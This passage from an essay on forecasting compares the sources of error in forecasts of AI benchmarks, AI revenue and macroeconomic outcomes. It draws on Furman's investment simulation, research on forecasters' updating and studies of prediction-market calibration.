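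The simulation adds only the spending above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending grew from mid-2024 and reached 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. Furman assumed that companies imported 75% of what they bought. GDP counts only domestic production, so about a quarter of the extra spending, or 0.3% of GDP, counted directly. With reactions elsewhere in the economy included, GDP was still about 0.3% higher than it would otherwise have been, and unemployment was 0.1 percentage points lower. Adding the boom in share prices, which encourages people to spend more, raised these effects to 0.6% and 0.3 points.

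If a forecaster had expected only half of that extra investment, the resulting error in their GDP forecast would be about 0.15%, or less than 0.1 points of growth a year. The AI Digest respondents' error on 2025 revenue would also have had little direct effect on a GDP forecast.

Much larger spending would not change this quickly. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* gives a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending for 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of US GDP a year. In Furman's simulation, if the extra spending keeps growing by 0.5% of GDP each year, output is only about 0.7% higher at the end of 2028.

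These figures may be somewhat low. In *What If?*, Furman warns that the model tends to show small responses, partly because it captures real offsetting effects and partly because its estimates come from calm periods. The simulation also covers only demand, which rises while companies build data centres. It leaves out the larger gains people expect from AI on the supply side, where workers or machines produce more per hour. Furman described the signs of those gains so far as "debatable and not large".

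Other evidence on productivity is mixed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion similar to Furman's. They find that AI use is growing rapidly but that most firms use it lightly or not at all. They judge AI's effect on aggregate productivity to be small, and think the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports a more optimistic view, that the economy has entered the "harvest phase" of a J-curve, when productivity rises after stalling or falling while firms learn to use a technology.

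Furman also uses the J-curve in an interview reported in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026). He says some firms have hired people to work out how to use AI and have no extra output yet, most have barely started, and perhaps 10% have already made large gains. He expects US labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast the same 2.5% for 2025–2029 if AI progress is moderate, and 3.2% if it is rapid. If most firms are still at the bottom of the curve, weak productivity figures in 2026 are poor evidence against higher growth in the 2040s.

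## Causes of error that the two kinds of question share, and causes they do not

A forecaster's error on a benchmark question is a reason to adjust their economic forecast only if its cause could also produce errors on economic questions. A habit of predicting values close to the latest figure could cause errors on both kinds of question. A developer's decision to train its models for one particular test could cause errors only on questions about that test, because it raises the score without changing what firms produce.

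### Anchoring on the present value

People who anchor start from a known figure and adjust it too little. This makes forecasts of fast-rising series such as benchmark scores and AI revenue too low, but leaves GDP forecasts about right in ordinary times.

The COCO forecasts in the Metaculus tournament are a clear case among benchmarks, because they drifted towards the old record while nobody published a better one. Interest rate forecasts are a similar case in economics. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) covers 22 series of forecasts from two long-running US surveys of about 40 professional forecasters each. For most variables, the average error a year ahead was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main exceptions were interest rates, which the forecasters put too high. Rates trended down over the period, and forecasters adjusted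 only partly.

Anchoring can make the same professionals make persistent errors on a series with a long trend and hardly any on others. If AI made economic growth rise year after year, their growth forecasts would probably become too low as well.

However, not all forecasters anchor on the present value. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster expected 32 times as much carbon capture as occurred, even though the amount being captured at the time was tiny. For both kinds of question, a survey could measure anchoring directly by showing the starting value to a random half of its respondents and comparing the two groups' answers.

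### Failure to project exponential growth

Some people extend a series by adding the latest increase each year when the series is growing by a constant percentage. This mistake causes a much larger error when growth is fast. If a company's revenue rose from $10 billion to $20 billion last year, adding $10 billion a year gives $50 billion after three more years, while doubling every year gives $160 billion. If GDP is growing by 2.5% a year, the same mistake gives total growth of 12.5% over five years instead of 13.1%.

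A forecaster who predicts a benchmark score by adding the latest increase to the current score may be too low while the score is climbing steeply and too high once it nears the 100% ceiling. The length of task that AI can complete has no ceiling, so forecasts of it are more prone to this mistake.

The AI Digest respondents only partly made the mistake of treating compounding growth as linear. Linear extrapolation of the revenue trends in their background notes gives about $9.4 billion for the end of 2025, and exponential extrapolation gives about $24.6 billion. Their median forecast was $16 billion, so they expected growth to compound, but too slowly. The experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also expected the time horizon to keep doubling, but probably too slowly.

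The Metaculus crowd made the opposite mistake. It projected exponential growth in the number of AI papers, but growth slowed. Its median forecast for the most computing used in any single training run by February 2023 was 81% above the recorded outcome. The true figure may have been higher, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 by then but had not released it. Unreleased models don't explain the error on paper counts, though. The crowd evidently understood exponential growth but misjudged how long it would last.

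### Slow updating in group averages

A group's average forecast can lag behind the news even when its members are careful. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, proposed a way to measure the lag. Suppose that in each period a share λ of forecasters learn nothing new and keep their old forecast, while the rest take in all the available information. Then

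average forecast = (1 − λ) × fully informed forecast + λ × previous average forecast

The fully informed forecast misses the outcome only by a surprise that nobody could have predicted. Substituting this into the equation and rearranging gives

outcome − average forecast = [λ ÷ (1 − λ)] × (average forecast − previous average forecast) + surprise

The left side is the group's error, which is positive when the group predicted too low. The bracket on the right contains the group's latest revision. An analyst can estimate λ ÷ (1 − λ) from the slope of a line fitted to many pairs of errors and revisions.

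For example, if a panel expects a score of 20% and new results justify a forecast of 40%, but only half of the panel updates, the average moves to 30%. The revision is +10 points, and the outcome will on average be another 10 points higher, so the slope is 1. If everyone had updated, the average would have moved to 40%, and the revision would not help to predict the error. A positive slope means that the group usually revises its forecast too little, and a negative slope means that it revises too much.

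Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that the same equation holds if all forecasters update constantly but see only noisy evidence and sensibly give it partial weight. One therefore cannot tell from the slope alone whether forecasters are inattentive or cautious.

For US professionals' inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010, the slope was positive, at about 1.2, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.54 in the formula. This implies that forecasters update every six to seven months on average, or that they give new information less than half the weight it would get if they were fully informed. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar delays in forecasts of GDP, unemployment and other variables, and in forecasts for 12 industrialised countries.

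At that rate of updating, the average forecaster's information is about three and a half months old. Revenue growing at OpenAI's estimated pace of 3.4-fold a year rises by about 43% in that time, while an economy growing at 2.5% a year expands by 0.7%. Forecasters who update equally slowly on both could therefore be far off on AI revenue and almost exactly right on GDP.

#### Why slow updating is not a fixed lean

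Slow updating makes forecasts too low after good news and too high after bad news. News about AI benchmarks has been mostly good, so slow updating would appear there as steady underprediction. GDP has good and bad years, so the errors would largely cancel out.

The regression can separate such delays from a fixed bias because the fitted line has a constant term. If a group's forecasts are too low by the same amount whether it has just raised, cut or kept its forecast, the constant captures that amount. *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable*, a working paper by Roman Frydman and colleagues, explains that economic theories of expectations make predictions about both the constant and the slope. For AI forecasts, a large constant on benchmark questions would point to question-type bias or forecaster bias, and a large slope with a constant of zero would point to slow updating.

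The delay also changes with circumstances. It was shortest around 1983–84, after a decade of economic turbulence, and lengthened in the calmer years that followed. It shrank substantially a few quarters into recessions, and Coibion and Gorodnichenko found no important delay after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Forecasters evidently update quickly when the news is hard to miss. The AI Digest respondents updated quickly when OpenAI announced o3's mathematics score, and the forecasts made afterwards turned out too high. A gradual rise in productivity would attract much less attention, so slow updating might last longer on economic questions.

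The size of the delay may be different for AI. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* finds that they do not, and attributes this to structural changes in the economy that nobody can foresee. AI may well be such a change.

#### Individuals who overreact in a group that underreacts

Bordalo and colleagues ran the regression on individual forecasts as well as on averages. The slopes for the averages were again generally positive, but most of the individual slopes were negative. People who raised their own forecasts tended to end up too high, while the average forecast generally did not move far enough.

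Forecasters can each overreact to their own evidence while their average forecast underreacts, if they see different evidence. Suppose the right revision is +10, and one forecaster's evidence suggests +20 while another's suggests 0. Suppose also that such evidence is noisy and deserves only 40% weight. Over many such cases, evidence of +20 will precede an actual change of +8 on average, so the first forecaster should revise by 8. If both forecasters instead give their own evidence 60% weight, the first revises by 12 and the second doesn't revise. The first has overreacted, yet the two revisions average 6, which is below the 10 that their combined evidence justified, because neither forecaster gave any weight to the other's evidence.

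In the model that Bordalo and colleagues fitted to the data, individuals' reactions to news were about 50% stronger than they should have been. Incentives could explain some of this overreaction. In earlier theoretical work that they cite, people rely too heavily on private information in winner-take-all contests, and some AI forecasting tournaments also pay prizes for accuracy.

If AI forecasters behave in the same way, a group's median can be too low even if none of its members underpredicts. Raising every individual forecast would then be the wrong correction, and a ranking test would not reveal the cause, because the cause is not a difference between people. Metaculus already makes its combined forecasts more extreme, which should offset part of the problem.

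The pattern has exceptions. Individuals underreacted to news about short-term interest rates. Other research that Bordalo and colleagues cite finds that stock analysts underreact when forecasting firms' earnings one year ahead but overreact when forecasting long-term earnings growth. Even the average forecast of long-term growth overreacts. By analogy, good news about AI could leave forecasts of next year's revenue too low and forecasts of distant profits too high. The AI Digest error on revenue and the Metaculus error on Alphabet's share price both fit this, though each is a single case.

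Economists also disagree about how individuals revise. Baley and Turén (2024), in *Lumpy Forecasts*, find that professionals change their inflation forecasts rarely and by large amounts, as if every revision took the same effort regardless of its size. But in the surveys that Bordalo and colleagues used, only a small share of forecasters left their forecast unchanged in a typical quarter. Reminders would help if forecasters of AI benchmarks seldom revise, but sharing evidence would help more if they revise often on different evidence.

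The Forecasting Research Institute could measure slow updating on its panel before any question resolves. The first equation above also implies that

latest revision = λ × previous revision + (1 − λ) × news

Three rounds of forecasts of the same quantity on the same date, such as the share of work hours that AI will assist in 2030, give two revisions to compare. If the panel's average forecast for FrontierMath moves in the same direction in both revisions, and its average for work hours does too, slow updating is a plausible shared cause of error.

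### Causes specific to benchmarks

Once a test becomes popular, developers can train their models on similar problems and adjust them to its format. Scores then rise faster than the models' ability to do similar work elsewhere. A forecaster who thinks only about general ability will underestimate the scores, but this will not cause a corresponding error in their GDP forecast.

Forecasters already try to allow for this, with mixed results, as the AI Digest forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench showed.

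Training towards a test also cannot explain the biggest surprises. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and the Millennium Prize Problems had no known solutions to practise on. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 top forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. AI solved one within months, so forecasters underestimated a real ability, at least in mathematics.

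Sudden jumps can make forecasters appear to underpredict even when their probabilities are correct. Suppose the record on a test is 40%, and a new method has a 30% chance of raising it to 60% within a year. Otherwise the record stays at 40%. The correct median forecast is 40%, but the average outcome is 46%. Over many such questions, an unbiased forecaster who gives the correct median will have an average signed error of −6 points. Records can't fall, so these errors don't cancel out. Outcome percentiles largely avoid the problem because they use the whole forecast.

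Revenue can jump too, as it apparently did with coding agents, but a single new method can raise scores on many tests within weeks.

How benchmarks are selected may also matter. A test on which AI already scores 95% can measure little further progress, so researchers write tests that AI fails, and tournament organisers ask about those. Some of the low initial scores come from problems that developers can fix quickly, such as a model's difficulty using the software a test requires.

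A low starting score does not always mislead forecasters. In the AI Digest survey, for example, the median forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact. Choosing benchmarks with low scores causes underprediction only if forecasters take a low score as a sign of lasting difficulty. Organisers choose GDP and unemployment mainly because governments publish them and people care about them. They may choose AI revenue because it has been growing unusually fast. Such growth often slows, so choosing it for that reason would make forecasts too high, but so far AI revenue has mostly exceeded forecasts.

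### Causes specific to economic outcomes

Recessions can skew growth downward, just as jumps can skew benchmark scores upward. If growth is 2.5% in a normal year and −1.5% in a recession, and a recession has a 15% chance, the correct median forecast is 2.5% but the average outcome is 1.9%. A forecaster with perfectly accurate probabilities who reports medians would overpredict growth by 0.6 points on average and underpredict benchmark scores. In practice the effect on growth forecasts is probably small, since Bordalo and colleagues found no clear bias in the average forecasts of most economic variables over several decades.

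The 2022 slump caused the largest economic errors in the Metaculus tournament. Research on long-term earnings suggests that errors about share prices may tend to go in one direction. After analysts raise their forecasts of a firm's long-term growth, the firm tends to fall short of those forecasts and its shares tend to do poorly. Forecasts of technology share prices made during enthusiasm for AI are therefore more likely to be too high.

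Supply shocks raise prices and delay construction. They contributed to the tournament's errors on graphics chips, and might explain part of the overprediction of climate technology. A power station or data centre can easily open two years late but hardly ever opens two years early, so forecasts of how much companies will build should tend to be too high, unless demand turns out much stronger than expected. A shortage of chips could also slow the training of new models, but developers can often raise benchmark scores by using better methods on the chips they have.

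Economy-wide totals also move slowly, which limits the size of forecast errors but does not bias them up or down. Bordalo and colleagues found that individuals overreact less on such persistent series, in which the next value tends to resemble the last. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that a series' persistence and the noisiness of information about it account for 20–30% of the differences in how slowly groups update. A panel could therefore update its forecasts of benchmark scores and GDP at different speeds.

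Agencies revise official statistics as more data arrive, which can change the measured error of a forecast. A growth forecast of 2.5% is too high if the first estimate is 2.3%, but too low if the agency later revises the figure to 2.7%. Bordalo and colleagues scored forecasts against the first published figures, which are closest to what forecasters could have known, and also checked later versions. Benchmark records change occasionally, as OSWorld's did, but interest rates and share prices are final on the day.

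### Whether bias follows the person or the subject

Evidence from other fields helps show which sort of cause is more common. In October 2026 a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. The forecasts covered 12 domains over a decade, with horizons from hours to years. According to the study's abstract, quoted in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026), events to which the crowd gave a probability of p% happened about p% of the time.

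Some domains departed from this pattern. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving technology, military conflict and international relations, and underestimated the chances of those involving elections. בליזובסקי (2026), in *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב*, gives the same four domains. Economics is not among them, which suggests that any tendency to overestimate or underestimate economic events was smaller or less consistent.

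The direction of error therefore depended on the subject, even on the same platforms. This supports question-type bias as the explanation, but people choose what to bet on, so those betting on a technology question may differ from those betting on an election.

The technology result is also the opposite of what we would see if forecasters generally underpredicted technology. It agrees with Dillon's finding that fewer AI developments happened by their deadlines than Metaculus forecasters expected. Early resolutions cannot explain the technology result, because they make events look more frequent than forecast. But technology is a broad domain, and both this result and Dillon's come from yes-or-no questions, where a bias may not extend to forecasts of test scores.

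Forecasting skill carries over more readily. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) compares crowds of elite forecasters with ordinary crowds three times as large. The elite crowds did much better both in prediction polls, where people state probabilities, and in prediction markets, where they trade, so their skill carried over from one forecasting method to the other. But skill and lean are separate. In Gilead's study, crowds were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, and NEWSru.co.il reports that their later gains in accuracy came mainly from better separating events that would happen from those that would not.

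AI forecasters' skill on ordinary forecasting questions did not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander writes that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. But around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts. Experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these. An economic forecast that assumes rapid AI progress is conditional, so a good record on ordinary questions is an uncertain guide to its accuracy, at least for AI forecasters.

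The Institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game, to check conditional forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to see how good a forecast was.

Alexander also calls AI a forecasting anomaly, because top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated its progress every year. Some experts deny that there is a problem. AI forecasters learn from human writing and may have absorbed human caution, but they don't underestimate everything, so their errors on AI seem to come more from the subject than from the forecaster.

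The table gives the direction of error to expect from each cause acting alone.

| Cause | Benchmark scores | AI revenue, spending and use | Technology share prices | GDP and employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring on the present value | Too low | Too low | Depends on the trend | Small, but too low if AI lifts growth |
| Failure to project exponential growth | Too low, then too high near the ceiling | Too low | Slightly too low | Negligible at normal growth rates |
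| Slow updating in group averages | Too low after good news | Too low after good news | Unclear, as long-term profit forecasts overreact | Either, mostly cancelling out |
| Training towards popular tests | Too low, unless forecasters allow too much for it | None | None | None |
| Jumps when a method changes | Average error too low if forecasts are medians | The same, if products improve suddenly | Either | Little |
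| Choice of tests that AI fails | Too low | None | None | None |
| Business cycles | Little | Either | Either | Either, slightly too high on average |
| Share-price swings | None | Little | Either, too high after enthusiasm | Little |
| Supply shocks | Slightly too high | Too high for construction | Either | Too high |
| Slow-moving aggregates | None | None | None | Small errors in either direction |
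| Revised statistics | Rare | Either, for surveys of use | None | Either |
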